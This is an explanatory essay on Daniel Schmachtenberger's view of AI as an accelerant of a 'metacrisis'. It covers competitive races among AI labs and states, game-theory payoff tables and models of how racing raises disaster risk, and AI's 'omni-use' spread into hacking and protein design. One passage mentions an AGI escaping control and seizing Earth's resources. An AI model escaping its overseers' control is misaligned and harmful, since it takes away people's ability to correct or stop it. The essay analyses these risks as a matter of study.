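# Daniel Schmachtenberger on AI and the Metacrisis

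## Schmachtenberger's work and the claim that global risks share one cause

Daniel Schmachtenberger speaks and writes about global catastrophic risk, the chance that war, ecological damage, engineered disease or artificial intelligence (AI) could cripple civilization. He treats these dangers as products of one process, in which people and institutions compete to achieve limited goals with increasingly powerful technology. He calls the risks and this process together the metacrisis. In his view, AI speeds up the process, and nobody can make AI safe while competition determines its purpose.

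Schmachtenberger is a founding member of The Consilience Project, which aims to improve public "sensemaking" and dialogue, according to the notes to The Great Simplification's *Silicon Dreams and Carbon Nightmares*. The Consilience Project describes itself as a publication of the Civilization Research Institute. Most of his audience knows him from hours-long recorded conversations, especially those with Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification, a podcast on energy, economics and the environment. Premises are often left half-stated in conversation, so much of the work of assessing his arguments is putting their steps in order.

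The conversations with Hagens began with a series called "Bend not Break". The second part came out in May 2022 (The Great Simplification, 2022) and the fourth in October (The Great Simplification, 2022). Civilization Emerging's *media library* lists a fifth and final part. In 2023 Schmachtenberger also discussed AI with Liv Boeree, a game theory specialist and podcast host. His first long discussion of AI with Hagens, The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), dates from May 17 of that year. "Development in Progress", a very long essay that he co-authored, followed in mid-2024, and he discussed it in The Great Simplification's *Moving from Naive to Authentic Progress*. A second AI episode followed in July 2024 and appears to be his last extended public statement on the subject. Skulljoy's *The AI Doc* lists the cast of a 2026 documentary on AI risk,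 which includes Boeree but not Schmachtenberger. His published case therefore concerns AI as it stood in mid-2024 or earlier.

### The vocabulary

"Polycrisis" means several crises that interact and worsen one another, without implying that they share a cause. For example, a war raises the price of grain and fuel, an indebted government can no longer afford subsidies, and the unrest that follows disrupts the next harvest. "Metacrisis" also implies that the war, the debt and exhausted soil all come from the same way of choosing and pursuing goals, and that more crises will come while it lasts. Schmachtenberger calls an underlying process that keeps producing new risks a "generator function". On The Great Simplification in 2023, Hagens offered "metacrisis", "polycrisis" and "the human predicament" as labels for the same thing. The distinction is worth keeping because there is plenty of evidence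 that crises interact, but that evidence does not show that they share a cause.

A multipolar trap is a situation in which each competitor gains by doing something that leaves all of them worse off if they all do it, and none can safely stop alone. Suppose ten crews fish one bay. Each crew earns more this season by landing more fish, but the stock collapses if all ten do so, and a crew that holds back just leaves fish for the other nine. Moloch is a figure of speech for the force that such traps seem to exert, made popular by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander in a 2014 essay. In this figure of speech, Moloch is what emptied the bay if no crew wanted it empty. The image suggests a single opponent, but there may be many separate games with different players and rules.

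The superorganism is Hagens's term for the world economy seen as one growth-seeking system that nobody steers. When a household buys a second car, a manufacturer adds a production line and a mining company digs a deeper pit, the world uses more copper, though none of them decided that it should. In Hagens's 2023 account, families, firms and states organize themselves around profit, profits add up to economic output, and output requires energy, materials and technology. People have handed the decisions to a market whose prices leave out most of the damage. He also argued that banks create money when they lend but do not create the interest, so borrowers as a group need a larger economy to repay. That last step is weaker than he made it sound, because banks spend much of the interest they receive on wages and dividends, and the money can return to borrowers without any growth. The pressure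 to grow has other sources, including rivalry, and Schmachtenberger relies mainly on those.

### From a narrow goal to a global risk

Schmachtenberger's argument starts with intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to achieve goals. Humans have more of it than other animals and have multiplied it through tools, language, markets and governments. He sees the trouble in the goals people pursue. On The Great Simplification, he asked whom any given improvement serves, for how long and by which measures. A narrow goal covers few people, a short time or a few measures, and pursuing it effectively can do great harm to whatever it leaves out. He said that all human-induced problems have to do with a skill at reaching goals "decoupled from picking long-term, wide definition, good goals".

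In Schmachtenberger's account, institutions can cause harm without greed, even when everyone involved means well. He imagined an agency tasked with ending world hunger, whose budget and leaders' jobs depend on the number of people fed. The staff can raise that number with methods that ruin topsoil, kill pollinators and deplete oxygen in coastal waters. If they refuse, they are replaced by people who will use them. Specialization makes large institutions capable, but it also ensures that most of their effects fall outside their area of responsibility.

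Artificial fertilizer, the main case study in "Development in Progress", shows how the steps connect. Early in the twentieth century, chemists seeking larger harvests learned to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia on an industrial scale. The Consilience Project credits the invention with significantly increasing food production and the number of people farms could feed, then describes its far-reaching harm to human health and the biosphere. For example, crops absorb only part of the nitrogen, and rain washes some of the rest into rivers and the sea, where it feeds blooms of algae. When the algae die, the bacteria that consume them use up the oxygen in the water, and fish flee or suffocate. The farmer's accounts include the yield and the price of fertilizer but not the damage to the fishery downstream, which economists call an externality.

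Rivalry then makes the method hard to refuse. A farmer who spreads less fertilizer has less to sell at the same market price. A government that discourages it must buy grain from countries that do not. Ammonia also goes into explosives, which gave states another reason to want the factories. Schmachtenberger illustrates this step with an older technology, the plow. In his thought experiment, which he conceded did not happen in exactly this way anywhere, some cultures believe in the spirit of the buffalo and will not castrate and whip an animal to make it pull, but their neighbors will. The neighbors harvest a surplus, grow in number, survive the bad years and win the wars. He said that a technology becomes "obligate" once it gives its users an advantage over rivals.

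Growth follows even if no one aims for it, because more food supports more people, who then need more food. Synthetic nitrogen began as an optional improvement, but after a century of this growth the world can no longer give it up without famine, so its side effects continue too.

He concludes from this sequence that fixing one risk only delays disaster. The Consilience Project presents climate change, nuclear war and species extinction as unintended results of attempts to solve other problems. Older tools had limited power and spread slowly, so their side effects stayed local or at least gradual. Newer tools can reach the whole world before anyone understands them. If the shared cause remains and technology keeps getting stronger, another danger, probably a larger one, will replace each one people remove.

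Suppose, for illustration, that civilization faces a 5 percent chance of catastrophe every decade. Over a century, the chance is about 40 percent. A reform that permanently halves the rate lowers the chance over a century to about 22 percent, but over two centuries it is again about 40 percent. The reform only delays the danger, as Schmachtenberger says. But if people halve the rate every decade, starting from 5 percent, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time stays just under 10 percent. Piecemeal repair can therefore succeed if repairs accumulate faster than new dangers appear. Whether they do is an empirical question that the existence of a generator function does not settle.

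### Intelligence and wisdom

Schmachtenberger uses "wisdom" to mean the capacity to judge which goals are worth pursuing and to hold back. Hagens suggested to him in 2023 that wisdom might differ from intelligence simply in having wide goals rather than narrow ones. If so, Hagens said, a nation that pursues narrow goals should outcompete one that also weighs fairness, nature and future generations. Schmachtenberger largely agreed. He said on The Great Simplification that China's absorption of Tibet did not show that Tibetan culture gave its people a worse life. He also said that cultures that weighed each decision for its effect seven generations ahead lost their wars to cultures that put their effort into weapons, extraction and population.

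Unlike people who simply oppose technology, Schmachtenberger considers it naive to renounce powerful tools on principle. A group that does so may be right about the tools, but it gives up its influence over what happens next. In his view, restraint has to bind all the serious rivals, or those who hold back will lose out to those who don't. On The Great Simplification (2024), he observed that the best solution is often to maintain or undo something, while markets and history books favor whoever makes something new. In The Great Simplification's *Ending the AI Arms Race* (2026), Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, credited him with the idea that godlike power requires matching wisdom, love and prudence.

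Schmachtenberger overstated the historical claim by saying that far-sighted cultures lost every time. The claim depends heavily on his own condition that the technology must confer a competitive advantage. Japan and the United States gave up leaded gasoline for ordinary cars decades before Algeria, the last country to do so, and did not fall behind the countries that kept it. Substitutes existed, and the harm fell largely on the population of the country burning the fuel, which gave its government a reason to act alone. Far-sighted cultures lose most reliably where the technology decides contests and the harm falls elsewhere or later, which is true of weapons but not of many industrial chemicals.

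### The dispute over progress

"Development in Progress" opens with the same additive, tetraethyl lead, which Thomas Midgley Jr., a chemist at General Motors, found in 1921 could stop engines from knocking. American cars put more than 200 million pounds of lead into the air in 1979, and the last national ban on leaded gasoline came only in 2021. The Consilience Project estimates that humanity lost nearly a billion IQ points as a result. Schmachtenberger gave a similar number for the United States alone on The Great Simplification (2024), so the figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude. The essay also estimates that lead caused 5.5 million heart disease deaths in 2019, but that figure covers lead from all sources, including paint, batteries and cookware as well as gasoline.

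Schmachtenberger and his co-authors borrow from developmental psychology to call the prevailing idea of progress immature. A small child cannot see past its own wants, and they think a society that counts economic and military growth while ignoring side effects has the same limitation. A society pursuing mature progress would identify externalities in advance and internalize them "as far as reasonably possible". The qualifier is sensible, but deciding what is reasonable is most of the difficulty. The analogy with child development proves little, because psychologists base their idea of maturity on the many adults they have observed, and there is no known example of a mature industrial civilization.

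Their targets include the kind of optimism associated with Steven Pinker, the psychologist who wrote *Enlightenment Now*, and Hans Rosling, the Swedish physician who wrote *Factfulness*. Both used long-run statistics to show that life has improved for most people, and by more than the public realizes. The essay disputes the usual account of life expectancy, education, poverty and violence.

Schmachtenberger and his co-authors overreach when they write that it is not at all clear that global poverty is falling. By the World Bank's measure, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to roughly a tenth three decades later. The number of people below a higher poverty line has fallen much less, but their share of the population has dropped too. The complaint that access to schooling has improved while results have in many ways deteriorated is harder to judge. Average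 scores can fall when schools admit children who previously had no schooling, even if every child learns more than before. Schmachtenberger and his co-authors accept that life expectancy has risen but object that many measures of the quality of life are declining. Some may be, but more children now survive, which is progress even by a broad measure. About four in ten children died before the age of five in 1800, and fewer than one in twenty do now.

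On violence, Pinker measures how often people kill one another, while the essay's argument is about how many people the available weapons could kill, so both can be right. Good averages over two centuries are weak evidence about a rare catastrophe that would end the trend, just as an insurer's years of profit are weak evidence about its losses in a major earthquake. This is the part of the critique that Pinker's and Rosling's charts cannot refute, even if they are accurate. Schmachtenberger himself is less critical of the charts than his essay is. Talking to Hagens in 2023, he listed antibiotics, Novocaine and lower infant mortality among the true parts of the story of progress, and he criticized the naive pessimism of seeing only the losses.

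### One cause, or one description?

The fertilizer case combines a failure to count harm with pressure from competition. The first can occur without the second, since a single world ministry of agriculture with no rivals, judged only on tons of grain, would still kill fish by polluting the same bays. With nuclear weapons, the harm is intended and every government that builds them knows the danger, but states keep them because other states have them. A tax or a regulator can often correct a failure to count harm. Competition can persist even when all the harms are known, and addressing it requires agreements that the parties can verify. Schmachtenberger groups both problems under narrow goals, and they do reinforce each other, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. He has not always spoken of a single source either. The show notes to an episode of Emerge, another podcast, refer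 to his "three generator functions of existential risk".

The claim may also be impossible to disprove. Nearly everything people do serves some goal, and when an action causes harm, the goal can always be called too narrow, either because it overlooked the harm or, if the harm was intended, because it excluded the victims. Any human-made disaster fits this description, including disasters with nothing else in common, so the description does not yet explain why one occurs and another does not. An account of narrow competition as a cause would have to make predictions, for example that risks grow fastest where rivalry is most intense, or that reducing rivalry in one field also lowers the danger in others.

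A weaker claim, that competition for narrow goals is a risk factor, is easier to defend. The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes a risk from a risk factor, a condition that makes many risks worse without being the origin of each. His standard example is hostility between great powers, which raises the chance of nuclear war, weakens cooperation against pandemics and encourages haste with new technology. If this weaker claim is right, competition for narrow goals deserves more attention than its effect on any single danger would justify, but people should still work on the individual dangers.

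Critics from the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, accept that technology and interconnection have raised humanity's capacity to destroy itself. They dispute the further claim that culture is too immature to manage that capacity. "Culture" here includes values, institutions, symbols and unspoken assumptions, which surely do not matter equally. The critics add that governments have often coordinated on serious threats, including chemical weapons, nuclear proliferation and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. They also doubt that one remedy for five problems is more likely to exist than five specialized remedies. Defenders of the metacrisis idea answer that such confidence rests on metrics that worked in the past but may stop tracking what people value once institutions optimize for them hard enough. This warning is fair, but it gives no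 reason to think that a single deeper remedy exists, which defenders still need to show.

Both sides could make more use of the ozone case. Midgley, the chemist behind leaded gasoline, also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, safe and stable refrigerants that turned out to destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments agreed to phase them out in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and production collapsed without any change in capitalism or in the rivalry between states. Manufacturers then switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. So far this is the generator function at work, with one fix creating a new problem. But in 2016 governments built on the first repair by amending the same treaty to phase down the replacements too. On The Great Simplification, Harris, who shares much of Schmachtenberger's outlook, cited the protocol, the Soviet-American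 work against smallpox and the water treaty between India and Pakistan as proof that rivals can cooperate. The water treaty is a weaker example, because India suspended its participation in 2025.

Treating the cause first may also take too long. Cultures change slowly, and many people who work on AI risk expect the decisive developments within years, so emergency measures may have to come before deeper change. Someone who thinks AI is by far the most urgent danger will also resist a framework that treats it as one symptom among many, alongside soil loss and chemical pollution. Schmachtenberger can reply that the same pressures will govern whoever carries out the emergency measures, which is a strong argument when AI companies are racing each other.

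Researchers in AI governance already accept much of Schmachtenberger's diagnosis. They write about races, failures of coordination and the ways one catastrophe can set off another. However, they tend to assume that modern industrial society has on balance served human values and that AI threatens to change this. Schmachtenberger thinks that society was already misaligned, meaning that its institutions pursue goals they shouldn't. He therefore sees a race between AI companies as the system's normal behavior, in which regulators are competing too, rather than as a defect that good regulation could fix.

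## Why competitors keep building AI they consider dangerous

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies went on to build more capable systems. Schmachtenberger's main explanation is that each company is in a multipolar trap, and that further pressures, from corporate law to rivalry between states, keep it there. *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (Schmachtenberger and Boeree, 2023) has a chapter titled "Bad People or Bad System?" In his talks with Hagens, Schmachtenberger mostly blames the system, though he does not excuse the people.

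### Tools that nobody can refuse

In Schmachtenberger's plow story, people who refused to whip a buffalo lost to neighbors who were willing to. The Consilience Project's *Technology is Not Values Neutral* (2022) describes how the plow also changed the winners. It produced surpluses, which people stored behind walls, and it favored farmers with strong upper bodies, which raised the standing of men. Farmers who beat an animal all day also found it hard to hold it sacred. A society that adopts a tool only to keep up may therefore lose the values that made it hesitate.

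The evidence for these effects is uneven. The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found in 2013 that descendants of plow-using societies still hold less egalitarian views about women's work. The religious claim is weaker, since farmers in India have plowed with cattle for thousands of years in a culture that reveres the animals.

AI can become compulsory much faster than the plow did. Schmachtenberger pointed out on The Great Simplification that human traders can no longer compete with high-speed trading software unless they use it too. He also described how a chatbot gained 100 million users in about six weeks, rivals released their own, and other firms built products on top of them, which made withdrawal difficult. (He named GPT-3, but the product was ChatGPT, and it took about two months.) However, these examples concern the use of AI. A bank that needs trading software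 can buy it without developing AGI. The plow argument explains why nearly everyone adopts AI, but it needs further steps to explain why a few companies race to build the most powerful systems.

### Who moves first, and who pays

In one of those steps, people who see mainly the opportunity in a technology get ahead. They spend their money on building and selling it, reach the market early, gain users and revenue, and use some of the revenue to lobby for favorable rules. People who see mainly the risk spend their money on analysis. If they conclude there is no safe way to proceed, Schmachtenberger said, they just "sit on their knowledge of the problem". He added that developers use the fact that nobody can foresee every consequence of an invention to claim that they could not have known, and barely try to find out.

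This selection happens even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten teams independently assess a system that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one team releases it is about 65 percent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse.

Google's experience partly fits the argument that cautious companies become irrelevant. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT appeared, and kept it from the public partly because it was concerned about errors and its reputation. After ChatGPT succeeded, Google released a rival within months. But Google did not become irrelevant, because it had the money, chips and researchers to catch up.

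Temperament may also matter less than Schmachtenberger thinks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which unsafe choices let them move faster. Players were more likely to make those choices when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the results. The stakes in a laboratory game are low, but the result suggests that replacing optimists with worriers would not be enough, because a worrier who falls behind may take the same risks as an optimist.

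Schmachtenberger argues that companies must maximize profit, and that limited liability gives their decision-makers "a bunch of upside" and little to lose if they cause harm. But American courts give directors wide discretion, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. It still needs investors' money to train its models, so the pressure to make a profit comes more from the cost of competing than from a legal duty. Limited liability protects shareholders, who can lose no more than they invested. It does not protect directors or engineers from prosecution or lawsuits over their own wrongdoing, although such cases are rare.

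With catastrophic risks, the limit on what a company can pay matters more. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the owners can lose only the $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $10 billion, a twentieth of the expected damage. Lawsuits can make companies pay for smaller accidents, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. But lawsuits cannot make a company pay for damage beyond its value, or for any damage if the disaster leaves no working courts.

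### A game with two laboratories

Even a laboratory that would pay for all the harm it caused could end up in a race. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the laboratory choosing the row, and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
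| **Races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival is careful, racing earns 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing earns 2 instead of 1. Racing is better in both cases, so both laboratories race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both were careful. Better information about the rival would not change either laboratory's choice.

If a laboratory loses 4 points when an inspector catches it racing, and the chance of detection is *p*, the penalty lowers a racer's average score by 4*p*. Without the penalty, racing scores 1 point more than care in either column, so care becomes the better choice once 4*p* exceeds 1, which requires a chance of detection above 25 percent. A 2-point penalty would require a chance above 50 percent. A penalty below 1 point would not make care the better choice even if inspectors caught every racer.

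Schmachtenberger interprets the Sabbath as a penalty of this kind. If anyone may work seven days a week, some people will, and they will get so far ahead that the others must follow or lose control of their lives. A law that threatens death for working on the seventh day removes the advantage of working every day. He argued that such a severe law would never have to be carried out, though the Bible tells of a man stoned for gathering sticks on the Sabbath. The law was also easier to monitor than an AI agreement, because neighbors can easily see who is working.

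His other example, mutually assured destruction, changes the payoffs themselves. During the Cold War each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so that, as he put it, "winning equals losing". Lowering the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and leaving out the penalty represents this. Care is now the best reply to a careful rival, because 3 beats 2, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, because 2 beats 1. If a laboratory thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, care earns 1 + 2*q* on average and racing earns 2, so care is better only if *q* is above one half. Each laboratory therefore has to believe that the other will probably hold back, and Schmachtenberger's worry about a rival "secretly doing it" applies here.

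He called mutually assured destruction an agreement, but it was mainly a result of the two arsenals, and later treaties helped to preserve it. It deterred the use of nuclear weapons far better than their manufacture. The world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. That weakens the analogy with AGI, since building AGI may itself cause the disaster.

AI developers' beliefs determine which of the two games they are in. A laboratory that expects to control the first AGI and profit from it faces the first table. A laboratory that expects an uncontrolled AGI to ruin everyone, whoever builds it, faces the second. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a model by Drew Fudenberg and Koh with a similar result. In that model, perpetual racing can be sustained when the shared risk is low but not when it is high, and restraint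 is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Convincing evidence that the danger is real and shared could therefore slow a race before anyone enforces a rule.

### How much danger a race adds

In the two-laboratory game each player is either careful or fast, but real developers can cut safety a little or a lot. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

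If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. The team values winning *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is 1 or more. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five.

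So far the model supports Schmachtenberger. But if two teams have an enmity of one half, the formula gives full safety and no disaster, without any agreement, penalty or change in motives. The same happens if skill matters sufficiently more than cutting corners. Competition therefore leads to a race to the bottom only if the rivals badly want to win and the technology rewards haste. Many people would say that AI meets both conditions, but the logic of competition does not establish that.

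Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when the teams learn their own capabilities, and it is equally high when they also know each other's. A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take more risk. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build trust through openness. An agreement needs inspectors who can check whether a laboratory is following the rules without revealing how far it has got, which is hard to do.

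Gan models the pace of development instead. In the main scenario, three laboratories take 18 months to race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the intensity of competition to produce the assumed speed. The comparison between policies is more informative. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

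Gan also finds that if every laboratory open-sourced its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, since nobody could get ahead. Sharing discoveries can therefore end a race in these models, even though knowing a rival's position can intensify one. In practice, releases come late, leave things out, and also reach foreign rivals.

### "We had better be the ones"

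In a 2024 conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger reconstructed the argument developers use to justify going ahead. They argue that AGI is inevitable because nobody can stop everyone from building it, and that whoever controls it first will run everything. If nobody can control it, those who build it second will be no safer than those who build it first. Developers therefore conclude that they can influence the future only by being first, and that this justifies almost any harm done on the way. Schmachtenberger called this the most extreme case he had ever seen of motivated reasoning, in which people reason their way to a conclusion they already want.

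His main evidence is that each developer concludes that it should be the one to win. If five companies each think they are the safest, at least four are wrong. He said "Nobody makes that argument" about the idea of helping a better-qualified rival. OpenAI did make it in its 2018 charter, which promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI has kept competing, so his claim is more accurate about what companies do than about what they say.

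The argument for racing can be correct even if it is convenient for the people who make it. In the first table, racing is the better choice even for a laboratory with no vanity or financial motive. But wishful thinking can distort the estimates behind the argument, such as how certain AGI is, how much worse a rival would be and how much one more competitor adds to the danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. A founder who joins the race to make it safer has to reduce the danger by more than their entry adds.

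Schmachtenberger repeated a joke from the AI safety community that the quickest way to increase AI risk is to start an AI safety organization. OpenAI's founders feared what DeepMind might do. People who feared what OpenAI was doing left to start Anthropic, which took $300 million from Google. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, then left and founded a company devoted to superintelligence.

Schmachtenberger wrongly said in 2023 that OpenAI had become a public corporation and a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, and its nonprofit board controlled the for-profit company, in which Microsoft had a large but non-controlling stake. The actual history supports his argument better, because a structure designed to put the mission above profit could not withstand pressure from employees and investors who had somewhere else to go. In November 2023 the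 board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for Altman's return, and within five days the board agreed to bring him back.

Anthropic is a harder test because it had promised to restrain itself. Boeree said in a TED talk that treaties prove people can escape such traps. According to the summary in *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, she also called Anthropic's scaling policy a step in the right direction. The policy committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. That situation is at the bottom of the first table, where the careful laboratory gets 1, and Gan's result on lone restraint gives the argument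 some support.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized in November, says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and accuses it of trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good". Schmachtenberger had made almost the same charge against the whole industry two years earlier. The day after the statement appeared, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and Hiscott and Hendrycks report that it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Those who build AI have far greater resources than those who warn about it. The statement's signatories do not necessarily share one diagnosis. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, another AI company, and Beff Jezos, a leading voice of the movement to accelerate AI.

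Anthropic can reply that it wants everyone to slow down. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the industry should slow development so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed the idea. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. A company trapped by competition would support a binding limit that also slowed its own work, so whether it supports one is a fairer test of its sincerity than whether it stops alone.

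### States, and the talk of a race

Governments could impose such a limit, but Schmachtenberger thinks they are trapped too. They want the economic growth they expect from AI because it pays for armies and alliances. They also reason that "if we regulate, then China won't, and we lose". President Donald Trump has come close to that wording. In September 2026 he said that "whoever wins AI wins". In November, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

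The premise about China is doubtful. Beijing published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, a month before Schmachtenberger made his version of the argument, though they dealt more with political content than with catastrophe. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) described Xi Jinping as the one asking for cooperation when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two agreed on some minimum safeguards, and that Washington had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. If the safeguards prove real, they are evidence against the view that rival states cannot agree. Trump's condition is also evidence against it, since a president who would accept limits as long as China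 did not pull far ahead is not determined to race whatever China does.

If the obstacle is a lack of trust, talk of a race can help to start one, as the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected in 2018. In the first table such talk changes nothing, because racing is the better choice either way. In the second it can be decisive, because racing becomes the sensible choice once a government thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to hold back. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and the United States built up its missile force, although it was already ahead. Schmachtenberger's claim that restrained cultures lost every time could have the same effect on people who believe it.

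Countries escaped this kind of trap when they phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Substitutes reduced the gain from cheating, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out. Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Air samples pointed to eastern China as a major source, the Chinese authorities acted, and emissions fell again. AI developers have no substitute that they expect to be as profitable as AGI, though narrower systems might supply some of the benefits. Air sampling can't detect a secret training run, but the largest runs need data centers big enough to show up in satellite images.

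## How AI could speed up every other risk

An agreement to stop the race for AGI would still leave companies, armies and governments with the AI they already use, which Schmachtenberger also considers dangerous. On The Great Simplification in 2023, he described an AGI that escapes control and takes the Earth's atoms for its own purposes as one risk within the metacrisis, alongside engineered pandemics, pollution from mining and many others. But he called AI that does what its owners want "an accelerant" of all these risks, because its owners are the institutions that already produce them.

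If Schmachtenberger is right, engineers could solve technical alignment and the danger would remain, since a perfectly obedient system working for an oil company would help it find oil. His argument depends on how people use AI, not on how close AGI is. He accepts that they can use it to treat cancer, improve batteries and develop geothermal energy, and he said that if he had a daughter dying of cancer, any call to slow that research would sound cruel. Because AI speeds up remedies too, it makes the world more dangerous only if it speeds up harms more.

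### One tool for every purpose

Military planners call a technology dual-use if it has both military and civilian uses. Rockets that carry warheads can also launch communications satellites. Schmachtenberger pointed out that a civilian market makes a military technology much harder to control. Once drones were sold to the public for filming, for example, terrorists could buy them too.

Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni use" because it can serve almost any purpose and improve almost any other tool. Computing can help design drugs and drones, which a nuclear weapon can't, and it also helps with propaganda, financial systems and the chips that run more AI. He says this is because people use their intelligence to make all other tools, and AI puts that kind of intelligence into a tool. A company that develops an ability for a good purpose therefore makes it easier for everyone else to use that ability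 for any purpose. For example, software that searches for medicines can also search for poisons. Schmachtenberger thinks the public has been lucky that people who want to kill strangers are often bad at technology and at organizing others, but AI could supply the skills they lack.

Evidence from late 2026 supports the claim that general ability carries over into specialized fields. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins through reasoning and code, a task usually done by specialized biology models. About 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News. Specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and people still had to make and test the proteins.

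It is also hard to remove one use of a general ability. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, but its predecessor had scored only 33 percent. Kimi kept about five sixths of its improvement, presumably because hacking consists largely of programming and reasoning. The removal did double the model's shortfall from a perfect score, but to remove the rest of its hacking ability, Moonshot would probably have to make it worse at programming.

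AI speeds up some risks more than others. Suppose AI makes the design stage of a weapons project ten times faster. If design takes a fifth of the project's time, the whole project gets only 18 percent shorter, but if design takes four fifths, it gets 72 percent shorter. Hacking is nearly all thought and code, so AI can speed it up a great deal. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, and better software helps much less with that.

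### Attackers and defenders

Omni-use technology is by definition useful for defense too. Finding a hole in a hospital's software takes the same skill whether someone wants to close the hole or exploit it, so Moonshot also made its model less useful to defenders. Software companies have some advantages over attackers. They can search their own code before they release it, and a single repair protects every customer who installs it.

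But many customers install fixes late. In March 2017, Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack, two months before the attack disrupted hospitals across Britain's National Health Service. If AI lets attackers exploit a flaw within hours of its discovery, a hospital that takes months to update its computers will be less safe, even if Microsoft's engineers also have better tools.

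In biology, defenders may be at a greater disadvantage, because a contagious pathogen spreads by itself while a vaccine must be tested, manufactured and administered. Scientists designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December, so faster design would have saved almost no time. Attackers face delays too, because they need materials and laboratory skills, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders. Whether AI favors attack therefore depends on which side has the slower physical steps, and governments can change that by speeding up vaccine production or making dangerous materials harder to get.

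### Three widening circles

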